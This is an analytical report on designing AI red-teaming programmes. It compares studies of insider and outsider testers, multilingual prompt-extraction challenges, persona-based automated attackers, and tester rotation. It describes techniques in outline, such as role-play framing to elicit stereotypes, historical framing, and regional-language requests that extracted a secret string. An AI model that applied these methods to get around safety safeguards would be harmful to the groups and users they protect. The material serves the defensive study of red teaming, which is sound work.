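In Nasr and colleagues' competition, only three people attempted all 29 scenarios used in the comparison. Some success rates are also hard to interpret. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a defence called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. It seems more likely that different people made the attempts, or that people reused attacks they had already perfected elsewhere, than that the defence made the model easier to attack.

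An organiser can reduce these problems by using part of the budget to pay testers for their time instead of their success. Each tester would get a random selection of scenarios, including ones that look dull, unpleasant or hard to break, and a fixed number of tries at each. The rest of the competition could stay open, so that people with an unusual idea can still pursue it.

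## Identity, language and lived experience of testers

Two testers with the same skills, pay and scenarios may still report different failures because they have lived different lives. Suppose a Korean company uses the email assistant to answer job applicants, and the assistant tells a graduate of a provincial university that she has done remarkably well considering where she studied. A tester from a top university in Seoul might never think to try such an application, or might try it and take the reply for a compliment.

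These two mistakes need different remedies. If outsiders don't think of the attack, the company needs testers from the group that the harm targets to attack the system, or at least suggest what to try. If outsiders think of the attack but misjudge the system's reply, anyone can attack as long as members of that group read the results.

### How STAR worked

Weidinger and colleagues report that most red teamers in earlier exercises were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most attacks were in English. In January 2024 they tried a method called STAR (SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming) on one of Google's chat models, partly to find out what difference a tester's identity makes.

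A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five settings: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Testers could choose the topic, and the program drew the other settings at random. The target group might be a race, a gender or a combination such as Black women. Members of the target group made half of the attacks on it.

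Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. The raters usually belonged to the group under attack. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the conversations in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator with the same kind of background read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating, and the researchers kept all three.

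The study involved 313 people living in the United States. Of these, 225 attacked and 286 rated at least once. They produced 8,360 conversations, averaging 16 turns. Rating took slightly more time than attacking (1,622 hours against 1,614), so a company that plans to match raters to groups should budget for the rating time.

### Insiders judged more strictly but did not clearly attack better

The table shows how often raters said that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule:

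| Rule under test | In-group raters | Out-group raters | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Only hate speech shows a clear difference. The combined figure for outsiders may be unreliable. It is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables, and even 39% is lower than the rate for either of the two rules it combines, which is impossible for an average.

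Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, describe this result as insiders rating the same conversation as more harmful. This is slightly too strong, because insiders alone rated 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%. The comparison is therefore mostly between different conversations from the same exercise, and some of the gap could come from the conversations rather than the raters.

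The written explanations suggest that the two groups also looked for different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to cite a refusal or a disclaimer as a reason to clear the model. A company that used only outsiders would probably miss some coded insults, while insiders alone might be more forgiving of a model that leaves offensive remarks unchallenged. Weidinger and colleagues drew these patterns from a sample of the explanations and did not count how often each one occurred.

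The results for attacks are much less clear. In-group attackers got the model to break some rule in 41% of conversations and outsiders in 35%, but outsiders were slightly more successful at breaking the specific rule they had been assigned (29% against 26%). Neither difference was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are equally effective, because a study of this size could easily miss a real gap of a few points.

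The insiders' 26% and the outsiders' 29% could also consist of the same failures or entirely different ones. Lived experience may help testers most in choosing what to try, but the study couldn't show whether insiders would have chosen better on their own, because the program told both groups whom to target.

The ratings also show how easily a study could mistake a difference in how groups judge attacks for a difference in how well they attack. If insiders and outsiders made equally good hate-speech attacks and each group rated its own, insiders would look like better attackers because, at the rates in the table, they would report success in 50% of conversations and outsiders in 41%.

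### What the structured instructions added

Weidinger and colleagues present STAR as a way to improve coverage. To check this, they took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's crowd workers, the 2023 DEF CON exercise, and real users who had flagged a bad reply, and sorted them by similarity into 20 clusters. About 42% of STAR's conversations fell into two clusters, on racism and on race and gender bias, as the instructions intended. The cluster on advice and recommendations held 30% of the real users' flagged conversations but only 1% of STAR's.

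STAR therefore let its organisers control where testers looked, but it didn't broaden the search overall. Its conversations were about as spread out as those from the two exercises with open instructions. That control may be enough for a company concerned with a particular harm, but testing the groups on its list evenly doesn't ensure that it covers what users will encounter.

The random combinations of race and gender in the testers' instructions, rather than the testers' own identities, revealed a failure that separate tests of race and gender would have missed. Neither the target's race nor gender made a significant difference alone, but the model produced stereotypes more readily about some groups of non-white women than about white men.

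### Twenty testers and one stereotype

STAR tested a model that is now long out of date. A more recent study of in-group testers, by Kim and colleagues at KAIST, used products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It concerned *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans assume that graduates of these universities are less able, and they may consider this fair rather than prejudiced because admission appears to depend on effort alone. An outsider could easily share the assumption.

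Kim and colleagues advertised on two Korean online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people expressed interest. They asked about bad experiences with the stereotype and screened for symptoms of trauma, which ruled out seven people. They chose 20, gave them 20 minutes of training, and asked them to spend 45 minutes trying to get a familiar chatbot to produce harmful output about *jibangdae* graduates. Participants could use six prompt templates, whose examples were deliberately about other subjects.

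Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The most common approach, giving the chatbot a prejudiced character to play, worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Asking it to report society's views worked in only seven of 16. Two other approaches worked every time, but participants tried them only six and nine times.

Lived experience shaped the attacks. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate and then gossiping about it on the phone. Others used imagined job interviews, blind dates and family meals. Several said they used their own discomfort at a reply to decide what to ask next. An outsider could have written any one of these prompts, but would probably have had fewer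 such situations to draw on.

Participants' experience also influenced how they judged the replies. They objected to advice that an outsider might have found sensible and kind, because it treated discrimination as a fact of life for the graduate to overcome. They found statistics harder to judge, and some classed a reply as safe because it seemed factual, although it had hurt them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no outsiders took part and call for a direct comparison. The study therefore shows what people with this experience can find, but not whether others would have found it too. The same people also made and rated the attacks, so 52 successes could reflect good attacks, strict judgement or both. Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49). They may have attacked better or counted more replies as harmful.

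A fair comparison would need to give insiders and outsiders equal conditions and have both groups rate every conversation without knowing who made the attack. The researchers could then see which failures only insiders elicited and, separately, which only insiders recognised.

### Nine countries, nine lists of prejudices

Two exercises in Singapore show what testers can contribute by knowing a language or a culture. Humane Intelligence ran the first, a nine-country exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, IMDA. It brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology in November 2024, and another 308 people took part online the following month. The participants looked for biased replies from four language models, in English and in their own languages.

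IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) records large differences between countries when experts discussed which prejudices mattered most at home. The organisers had started from nine categories, based mostly on a test set built for the United States. India's experts put caste first, which wasn't among the nine, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's pointed out that prejudice about age there often works against the young. Drawing on this local knowledge, the organisers added a category for biases specific to one country before testing began.

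Some of the failures would also be nearly invisible to someone who didn't know local names and stereotypes. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told the model to choose their names. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A reader in Singapore would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names and see that the model had matched each ethnic group to the vice that local stereotypes assign it.

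Local knowledge still didn't lead to agreement about what counts as bias. One tester flagged a reply that suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. In its report, IMDA questions whether the reply was biased, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Testers and annotators (who checked the testers' reports) had their own ideas of bias, and the annotators found it hard to mark borderline replies as either harmful or not.

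In IMDA's exercise, annotators accepted 67.2% of testers' reports in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA calls these figures success rates and takes them as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English. But the percentages are shares of the replies that testers had already flagged, so they measure how often annotators agreed with testers. At the event, IMDA's staff scored the English reports, while an annotator from each country scored the regional-language ones. The gap may reflect weaker safeguards, more sympathetic annotators, or testers who recognise bias more reliably in their own language. IMDA warns that the results are only indicative.

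### The same testers in two languages

The 2026 exercise did not depend on anyone's opinion of a reply. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a secret string of text from seven simulated apps. Either they got the string or they didn't. They attacked each app in English and in their own language, so this comparison keeps the people the same and changes the language. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, by type of attack:

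| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting gaps in how well the app understands a language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting how the app processes unusual text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using authority, politeness or local customs | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Attacks with unusual text succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages. Attacks that relied on social conventions did worse, so cultural knowledge didn't make every kind of attack more effective. The apps ran on two fairly small open models, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. Each tester faced the same seven puzzles in both languages, so solving a puzzle in the first language could have helped them solve it in the second.

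Individual cases suggest that a company can't rely on translating its English attacks. Singaporean testers found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. Vietnamese testers quickly solved the easy puzzles in their own language, but had much less success with the same approach on apps in other languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports the most extreme case, in which one tester needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get data from an app in English, but the first simple question worked in Khmer.

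A team that spoke only English would have missed that failure, even if its members were of Cambodian descent. A foreigner with fluent, colloquial Khmer might have found it just as quickly. The Khmer case is therefore good evidence for hiring testers who speak customers' languages, but it provides little evidence about the effect of identity.

### Does demographic variety raise coverage by itself?

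None of these studies shows that belonging to a group in itself helps testers find more failures. STAR, the only one to compare attacks by insiders and outsiders, found no significant difference in their success, but it did not count distinct failures. The rest of the evidence suggests that specific knowledge helps, such as how Singaporeans read a name or what Korean parents say about tutors. People often gain such knowledge by belonging to a group, so recruiting from that group is a reasonable way to look for it, although not every member will have it.

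The two Korean cases show how a company could recruit testers by nationality and still miss an important form of discrimination. South Korea's experts in the 2024 exercise ranked gender, geography and physical appearance as their main concerns. Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which discrimination by university prestige ranked as the most severe kind that South Koreans experience. Geography may partly cover university prestige, but a red team that worked only from the experts' three categories could easily have missed the graduates whom Kim and colleagues studied. A recruitment form with questions about age, gender and ethnicity would not have identified them either.

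Members of a group also differ from each other. All of Kim and colleagues' participants had encountered the *jibangdae* stereotype, but two said it did not make them uncomfortable at all and two said it made them very uncomfortable. In STAR, where most raters belonged to the group under attack, overall agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect (0.50). Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules, for instance about whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it.

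One tester therefore can't represent a whole group. If 40% of a group's members would recognise a certain insult, there is a 40% chance that a single member will catch it and a 78% chance that at least one of three will, if they judge separately ($1 - 0.6^3$). Even in STAR, only about six of the 313 participants were non-binary, and the researchers recruited fewer Asian and Hispanic men than they had planned. The researchers wanted attacks spread evenly across groups, but these groups received less than an even share. A strict matching rule can reduce testing for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

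Recruiting a few insiders also does little good if the company ignores them. When five people rate a reply by majority vote and only one recognises the insult, the reply passes four to one. STAR's arbitration is better because the arbitrator reads the raters' reasons and the researchers keep the dissenting rating. But it applies only when ratings are far apart. If one rater says "probably broke the rule" and the other says "probably didn't", the reply does not go to arbitration.

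Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people affected have the most legitimate say in whether something is harmful. This is a strong argument about who should decide, but insiders' higher rates in STAR don't show that they were more accurate, because there is no independent standard of harm to check them against. Insiders also disagree among themselves, so a company still needs several of them and a rule for settling disputes. It could publish both insiders' and outsiders' ratings so that readers can see which findings depend on whose ratings are used.

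### What testing costs the people it is meant to protect

In-group testers have to provoke insults against themselves. Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires just before and just after the 45-minute task. The table shows the size of each change as Cohen's $d$, which is the average change divided by how much it varied between people. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

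| Measure | Change | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | |

The rise in distress is large for such a short session, especially since the researchers had excluded the people who seemed most at risk. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some came to believe what the chatbot said because they thought it had learned from millions of people and was telling them what others privately think. One participant never got the chatbot to call him inferior, but still felt ashamed of having tried so hard.

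Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of this came from insults against participants' own group and how much from 45 minutes of offensive text about anybody. It also didn't measure whether the effects lasted. The fall in group esteem barely reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$), and with this many measures, one such result could be due to chance.

The evidence for these benefits comes from interviews rather than questionnaires. Participants described pride in a successful attack, a more critical view of AI, and a sense of protecting people like themselves. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time. These accounts deserve weight because participants know best whether the work was worth it to them. But people who volunteer for a study of the stigma they face may be unusually willing to confront it, and most had just spent two hours with sympathetic researchers. Paid testers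 who do this every day may feel differently.

Kim and colleagues ask who gains when a company includes a stigmatised group in its testing. If the company gets a list of failures and the testers get $38 and an upsetting experience, inclusion looks much like extraction. The study's protections included full pay for anyone who stopped early, a psychologist who watched for distress, and a session afterwards to talk about the experience. Kim and colleagues also suggest counting good replies as findings, so that testers can succeed without the chatbot insulting them. The study did not test which of these measures helped.

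A company can also reduce the burden by dividing the work. STAR does not suggest that insiders must make every attack themselves, so they could draw up the list of things to try and rate a sample of the replies, while outsiders hold most of the conversations. Reading insults is still unpleasant, but moving testers between subjects may limit how much each of them reads. Some insiders will prefer to attack, as many of Kim and colleagues' participants did, and the company should let them choose.

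## Giving testers a role or persona to adopt

Provoking an AI system to insult one's own group is upsetting, and a company may struggle to recruit enough people who can do it. It could instead ask other testers to adopt a persona, which is a description of a person whose point of view they try to take. A graduate of a top Seoul university could write to the email assistant as a provincial graduate might, or a language model could do so thousands of times. A persona's value depends on what the tester, human or model, already knows about such people, because adopting one gives the tester no new experience.

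### Inspectors who read as somebody else

Software engineers studied assigned roles long before anyone red-teamed a language model. In perspective-based reading, several inspectors look for mistakes in the same document, often a specification of what a planned program must do. Each inspector takes the role of someone who will depend on the document. The tester writes a test for every requirement and asks, for example, whether another requirement would give a contradictory result. The designer drafts a design, and the user drafts a manual. Each role consists mostly of a task, so it doesn't require much imagination.

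Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried this with professional developers at a NASA centre, 12 in a pilot and 14 in the main experiment. The developers first inspected two documents in their usual way. They then learned one of the three roles and inspected two more. The researchers had planted between 15 and 29 defects in each document. Nobody worked in a team, but the researchers pooled the individual results to work out what teams of three would have found:

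| Run and type of document | Usual reading | One reader in each role | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.07 |
| Pilot, NASA flight software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| Main experiment, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | Below 0.001 |
| Main experiment, NASA flight software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.04 |

Every participant used the role on the second day, so practice may explain part of the gain. A control group that read in the usual way on both days would have shown how much, but the study had too few participants to include one.

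Most of the benefit of the roles may also have come from each person reading more effectively, although the designers meant the roles to make team members notice different things. On the general documents in the main experiment, the average individual found 24.6% of the defects with the usual method and 32.1% in a role. If three readers' misses were independent, that improvement alone would raise the share found by a team from 57% to 69%, a gain of 12 points. The simulated teams gained 14 points, so differences in what the readers noticed may have added only a little.

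Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested whether readers in different roles find different defects. They gave each of 30 Swedish master's students one of three roles and one of two documents. They found no significant difference in which defects the three roles uncovered. In each document, the students together found 24 defects, including ten found by readers in all three roles. Readers in the user's role found one defect that the other roles missed in one document and none in the other. With only five readers per role for each document, these counts are rough, though a simulation suggested that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences.

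Of the nine earlier experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise, three compared roles with ordinary reading, and all three found some advantage for roles. The experiments that found no clear advantage tested a related method, which assigns each inspector a class of defect to look for. One of the three favourable experiments, with 66 students, found a significant benefit for people with little or moderate experience but not for the most experienced. People with roles were also less productive, so some of the extra defects may have taken extra time to find. *An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* reports that, among 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, teams with roles found more distinct defects in code than teams with checklists.

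At NASA, developers who had spent years as designers, testers or users did no better in that role than newcomers, and some experienced developers admitted going back to their old habits. This suggests that a role can help someone who has never held it, if it comes with a clear procedure. But these experiments did not test AI systems. They compared developers and students in a role only with similar people without one, so they don't show whether a developer in the user's role can replace actual users, as a company would want.

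A company could still use the procedure. Testers of the email assistant could list what someone without a smartphone would need to ask after losing a password, try each question, and check whether that person could follow the answer. Telling them to "think like a pensioner" gives them little to do.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a group's view at the group's request, whatever they really believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and others have compared such role-players with people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and read arguments supposedly from three other participants, two of whom agreed with her. Depending on the version of the experiment, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation,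 or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical ones.

*Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?* reprints an abstract with results for the same three-way comparison. Sincere dissent led to a greater proportion of original thoughts, more consideration of the opposing view and more changes of mind. The devil's advocate led people to think of further support for what they already believed.

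*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters simply because people suspect they don't mean what they say. Participants were told that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, told that the advocate disagreed with it, or not told the advocate's opinion. The sincere dissenter produced better results than the advocate in all three conditions, measured by the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. Even an advocate known to believe the argument did worse, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the effect. One possible reason, suggested in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

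These experiments did not involve AI, and they measured how dissent affects the people who hear it. A red teamer's main job is to find failures, and a role-player might find as many as a sincere critic. The results are more relevant to how developers respond to the findings. A developer who knows that a tester was only playing an offended customer may look for reasons to dismiss the complaint, but might have given it some thought if it had come from a customer who really was offended.

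### How PersonaTeaming works

PersonaTeaming is an automated method that gives an attacking model personas. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple introduced it in 2025 and extended it in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a seed prompt, a harmful request from the HarmBench test set.
2. A person supplies a persona, or GPT-4o generates one to suit the seed. Expert personas have a profession, skills and often a motive. Everyday-user personas have an age, ethnicity, religion, political views, wealth and habits.
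3. If GPT-4o generated the persona, it then scores from 0 to 1 how well the new persona and the current one suit the seed. The program keeps the better one, or the new one if they tie.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the seed as the persona might have put it.
5. The target model replies, and GPT-4o judges whether the reply is unsafe.

The score in step 3 is a guess about which persona would attack well, and the program chooses the persona before trying the attack. The score doesn't measure whether the persona resembles a real person.

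In most of the tests, personas were added to RainbowPlus, an existing automated attacker that rewrites seed prompts to fit a category of harm and a style of attack, such as misspelling. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that personas raised RainbowPlus's attack success rate by up to 144.1% in relative terms. RainbowPlus succeeded with 11% of its prompts on its own and 28% with the best persona, a rise of 17 percentage points. (The rounded rates would give 155%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.) GPT-4o wrote the attacks, was their only target and judged the results.

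The best persona was a "historical revisionist", a fictional historian whose prompts often set the request in the past. RainbowPlus already had a historical attack style, which was common among its successful attacks. The persona may therefore have worked mostly by making the attacker use one effective trick more often.

### Nine conditions and six targets

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two models each from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family, all of which are now old. They used up to 150 seeds and the same nine conditions. The researchers wrote four of the personas, and GPT-4o generated the rest. The program produces several prompts in each round, and the third column shows the share of rounds with at least one success. All figures are averages over the six models.

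| Condition | Attack success rate | Rounds with a success | Prompt diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| With the political strategist | 21.0% | 67.7% | 0.553 |
| With the historical revisionist | 25.7% | 78.0% | 0.580 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 54.5% | 0.565 |
| With the yoga instructor | 13.3% | 55.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 62.2% | 0.632 |
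| With generated everyday users | 16.0% | 60.8% | 0.670 |
| Generated experts without RainbowPlus | 19.0% | 57.0% | 0.510 |
| Generated everyday users without RainbowPlus | 14.2% | 56.8% | 0.535 |

The revisionist's relative gain was 144% on GPT-4o but 68% on average. Its absolute gain was 12 to 17 percentage points on the OpenAI and Qwen models but only three on each of Google's. The two everyday-user personas the researchers wrote did slightly worse than no persona. Deng and colleagues consider generated expert personas the best compromise because these clearly raised both the success rate and the diversity score.

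They also suggest that a persona's stated motives make attacks succeed, while demographic details make them more varied. The claim about demographic details is doubtful, since the stay-at-home mother persona has plenty of them and scored below the baseline on diversity. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of motives, because the experts and everyday users differ in profession, skills and much else. A fairer test would compare the same persona with and without its motive, and with irrelevant text of the same length in the motive's place, in case any extra context helps.

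### Varied prompts and varied failures

Deng and colleagues present personas as a way to explore a wider range of attacks, and it is tempting to read the diversity column as evidence of wider coverage. The score is

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{Self-BLEU},$$

where Self-BLEU measures how many words the prompts have in common. Suppose two eight-word requests to the email assistant are identical except for two words, which name the file it should forward. They share six of their eight words, so their diversity is $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$, even if they expose two separate leaks. Two requests for the same file with no words in common would score 1 and expose one leak.

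The researchers' results show that the diversity score is a poor guide to breadth. The historical revisionist's prompts were slightly less diverse than the baseline's but succeeded in 78% of rounds, while prompts from generated everyday users were the most diverse and succeeded in only 61%. The share of successful rounds is probably a better guide to breadth than shared vocabulary, because rounds can differ in the harm and style of attack. But it doesn't count distinct failures, since many rounds may expose the same one.

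Generated experts raised the success rate by almost half but the share of successful rounds by only four percentage points, so most of their extra successes came from getting several prompts through in the same round. This result is closer to team A's 90 successes than to team B's nine failures.

Two further measures compare meaning instead of words, using a program that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. One is based on how each successful prompt differs from its seed, the other on how it differs from the most similar failed prompt, and both calculate how much these differences vary. Generated everyday users scored highest on both, but only 4% and 6% above the baseline. These measures can detect a change of topic even when the words are familiar, but they still describe only what the attacker wrote.

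The seeds also limit coverage, as they did for DALL-E 3, because GPT-4o chooses a persona to suit a harmful request that someone has already written. The persona therefore mainly changes who is asking and how.

### One model behind every persona

Personas written by the same model all share its gaps in knowledge, so 200 of them are not equivalent to 200 separate testers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that GPT-4o knows a particular Korean stereotype well enough to build an attack around it. The chance that any of its personas uses the stereotype is then at most 40%, however many it adopts. If 200 real people each had an independent 40% chance, at least one would almost certainly use it, although in practice real people's gaps partly overlap too.

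The instructions for generating everyday users narrow the range further, since each description is meant to include a state, whether the person is Hispanic, and whether they are a Democrat, Republican or Independent. These categories don't suit someone living outside the United States, such as a graduate in Busan. The instructions also include the researchers' own personas as examples, which Deng and colleagues warn may influence what the model generates.

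Even when a model has information about a group, that information may be mostly stereotype. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which personas led language models to produce biased or stereotyped text, and they found some of their own generated personas stereotypical. A stereotyped persona may fail to represent the people who differ most from the stereotype. It could also mislead a company that tests how an assistant treats mothers, because the test would show only how the assistant treats a stereotypical mother.

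A persona can also have less influence than its label suggests. The researchers listed the ten terms that most distinguished the stay-at-home mother persona's successful prompts from its unsuccessful ones. The list included "homemade" and "mom discreetly", but six of the terms referred to history, mostly Prohibition and the Great Depression. Many of the successful prompts seem to have relied on the same historical trick as RainbowPlus's.

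Personas also don't change how replies are judged, which is where STAR's insiders and outsiders differed most clearly. PersonaTeaming changes the attacker's supposed identity but has GPT-4o decide whether each reply is harmful. If GPT-4o misses a coded insult that the persona provoked, the program records a failed attack. PersonaTeaming (2025) warns that AI judges may do badly on subjective questions, including bias against marginalised groups.

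A persona doesn't need to reproduce anyone's ingenuity to test whether a model treats different users equally. Deng and colleagues propose checking whether a model stays equally safe and helpful when the same request seems to come from a retired farmer, a non-native speaker or a parent at home. An unexplained difference would itself be a failure. To attribute it to the supposed speaker, a company would have to change only the details about the speaker and keep the request the same. PersonaTeaming rewrites the whole request, so its success rates can't be used for this comparison.

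### When people write the personas

Letting people write the personas should bring in some knowledge that the model lacks. For the 2026 paper, 11 professional AI evaluators tried a version of PersonaTeaming with an interface for writing personas. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using RainbowPlus-style categories and 30 using personas. Everyone did these in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of personas from that of practice.

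Ten of the 11 practitioners wrote a persona based on themselves. These personas tended to mention hobbies, jobs and where the person grew up, while those in the third person focused on skills. The practitioners were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when they wrote as "I". One said that doing so "felt too close and I kept pulling back", whereas using a fictional character made the work feel like an experiment.

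Deng and colleagues suggest that writing as a third-person persona could make the work less stressful for testers, though they did not measure distress. They also recognise that it may take the prompts further from real experience. For example, a provincial graduate who invents a character may push the assistant harder but leave out a remark that an interviewer once made to them. A company could let testers switch between writing as a persona and writing as themselves, then compare what each approach finds.

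All the participants were surprised by prompts that the system had written from their own personas, and several used its suggestions when they were stuck. But one observed that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Participants also had to do a good deal of work themselves. Those who edited the generated prompts more tended to have more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded, while another wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times.

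Both correlations come from only 11 people, so they are very uncertain. They may also largely reflect how people divided a fixed half-hour, since working on another persona left less time for editing. They are still a reason not to judge a red team by the number of personas it has used.

### Comparing personas with real testers

The 2025 paper states that the method is not designed to reproduce what real testers with these backgrounds would do. Checking whether it does would require an experiment with real testers. For the email assistant, a company could recruit several provincial graduates and compare them with other groups given the same target, brief and number of tries. One group of outsiders would have no persona, and another would be told to write as provincial graduates. A model would attack with no persona, with personas it had generated, and with personas written by graduates. The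 brief should let everyone choose their own situations, because a fixed list of seeds would remove much of what real experience might add.

Insiders and outsiders would then rate every reply blind, and the researchers would count the distinct failures each group of testers found. The overlap would matter more than the totals. Suppose the graduates find 30 failures and the model's personas find 25. If 24 are the same, the personas have found 80% of the graduates' failures, and the company might reasonably use them for routine tests between rounds with people. If only five are the same, the personas have missed 25 of the graduates' failures but found 20 that the graduates missed. The personas would then be a poor replacement for the graduates but worth running alongside them.

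## Rotating testers between tasks and roles

Rotation changes a tester's task, or who does it, whereas a persona changes only the point of view the tester writes from. In *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft advises companies that plan several rounds of testing to decide whether to switch testers' assignments each round "to get diverse perspectives on each harm and maintain creativity". It adds that companies that switch should give testers time to get up to speed on the new harm. Microsoft cites no evidence for either benefit.

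People use the word "rotation" for at least four different changes. For the email assistant, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Possible gain | Possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm a tester looks for | An engineer moves from hidden commands to abusive replies | New ideas about abusive replies | Time to learn about a new harm |
| The tester on a system | Another engineer takes over the assistant | Fresh attention and different habits | Knowledge of the assistant |
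| The side a person works on | An attacker starts building safeguards, or a defender starts attacking | Knowledge of how the other side works | Independence from the safeguards |
| The outside evaluator | A different organisation takes over the evaluation | Distance from the developer | Access and knowledge built up over time |

Evidence that one of these changes helps doesn't show that the others do.

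Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of rotation among people who red-team AI systems. *CART* (2026) comes closest, but its testers were AI models. It paired each of seven models as attacker with each of the seven as judge, for a total of 49 runs against one target, Kimi. The judge's feedback guided the attacker's later attempts, so the experiment shows how the pairing affects what a run finds. But each model kept its role throughout a run, and none took over a task that another had been doing. Evidence about newcomers and returning testers has to come from other fields.

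### Factory auditors who come back

Brands that buy from overseas factories hire auditors to check working conditions, and sometimes the same auditor returns to a factory. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors worked through a list of items such as child labour, working hours and blocked emergency exits, marking each as a violation or not. They reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

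The table shows how that number varied, after the researchers allowed for differences between factories and for other features of the audit:

| Comparison | Violations reported |
| --- | --- |
| Team with a returning auditor, against an entirely new team | 4% fewer (about 0.3) |
| Supplier or its agent pays, against the buyer paying | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |
| All-female team, against an all-male team | 6% more (about 0.35) |
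| Mixed team, against an all-male team | 7% more (nearly 0.5) |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more (about 0.14) |

Teams with a longer-serving member also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.

The difference for returning auditors is small: an entirely new team would report roughly one more violation in every three audits. Two extra training courses were associated with about the same difference, and having the buyer pay was associated with twice as much. If the same pattern holds for red teams, a company that can't rotate its testers might get a similar benefit from training them. The gender results are less likely to carry over, because auditors told Short and colleagues that female factory workers talk more openly to women, and testing an AI system doesn't involve interviewing workers.

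Factories also seemed to improve between audits. On average, auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second, and 0.6 fewer in the fourth than in the third. Since nobody can return to a factory before its second audit, a simple comparison of new and returning auditors would have made the returning ones look far more lenient than they were. Short and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of earlier audits. A company that compares new and returning red teamers has the same problem if developers fix failures between rounds.

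The auditing company assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, not by how many violations it expected. This makes the comparison fairer, but the assignment was not random, and Short and colleagues accept that some unmeasured difference could explain the results.

They offer two explanations for the effect. Returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they noticed last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers. *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, argues that the finding supports rotating auditors to stop long-term clients from capturing them. The data can't show which explanation is right. A new checklist might be enough if auditors keep looking in the same places, but somebody else needs to do the audit if they have become friendly with the managers.

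### Restaurant inspectors on their first visit

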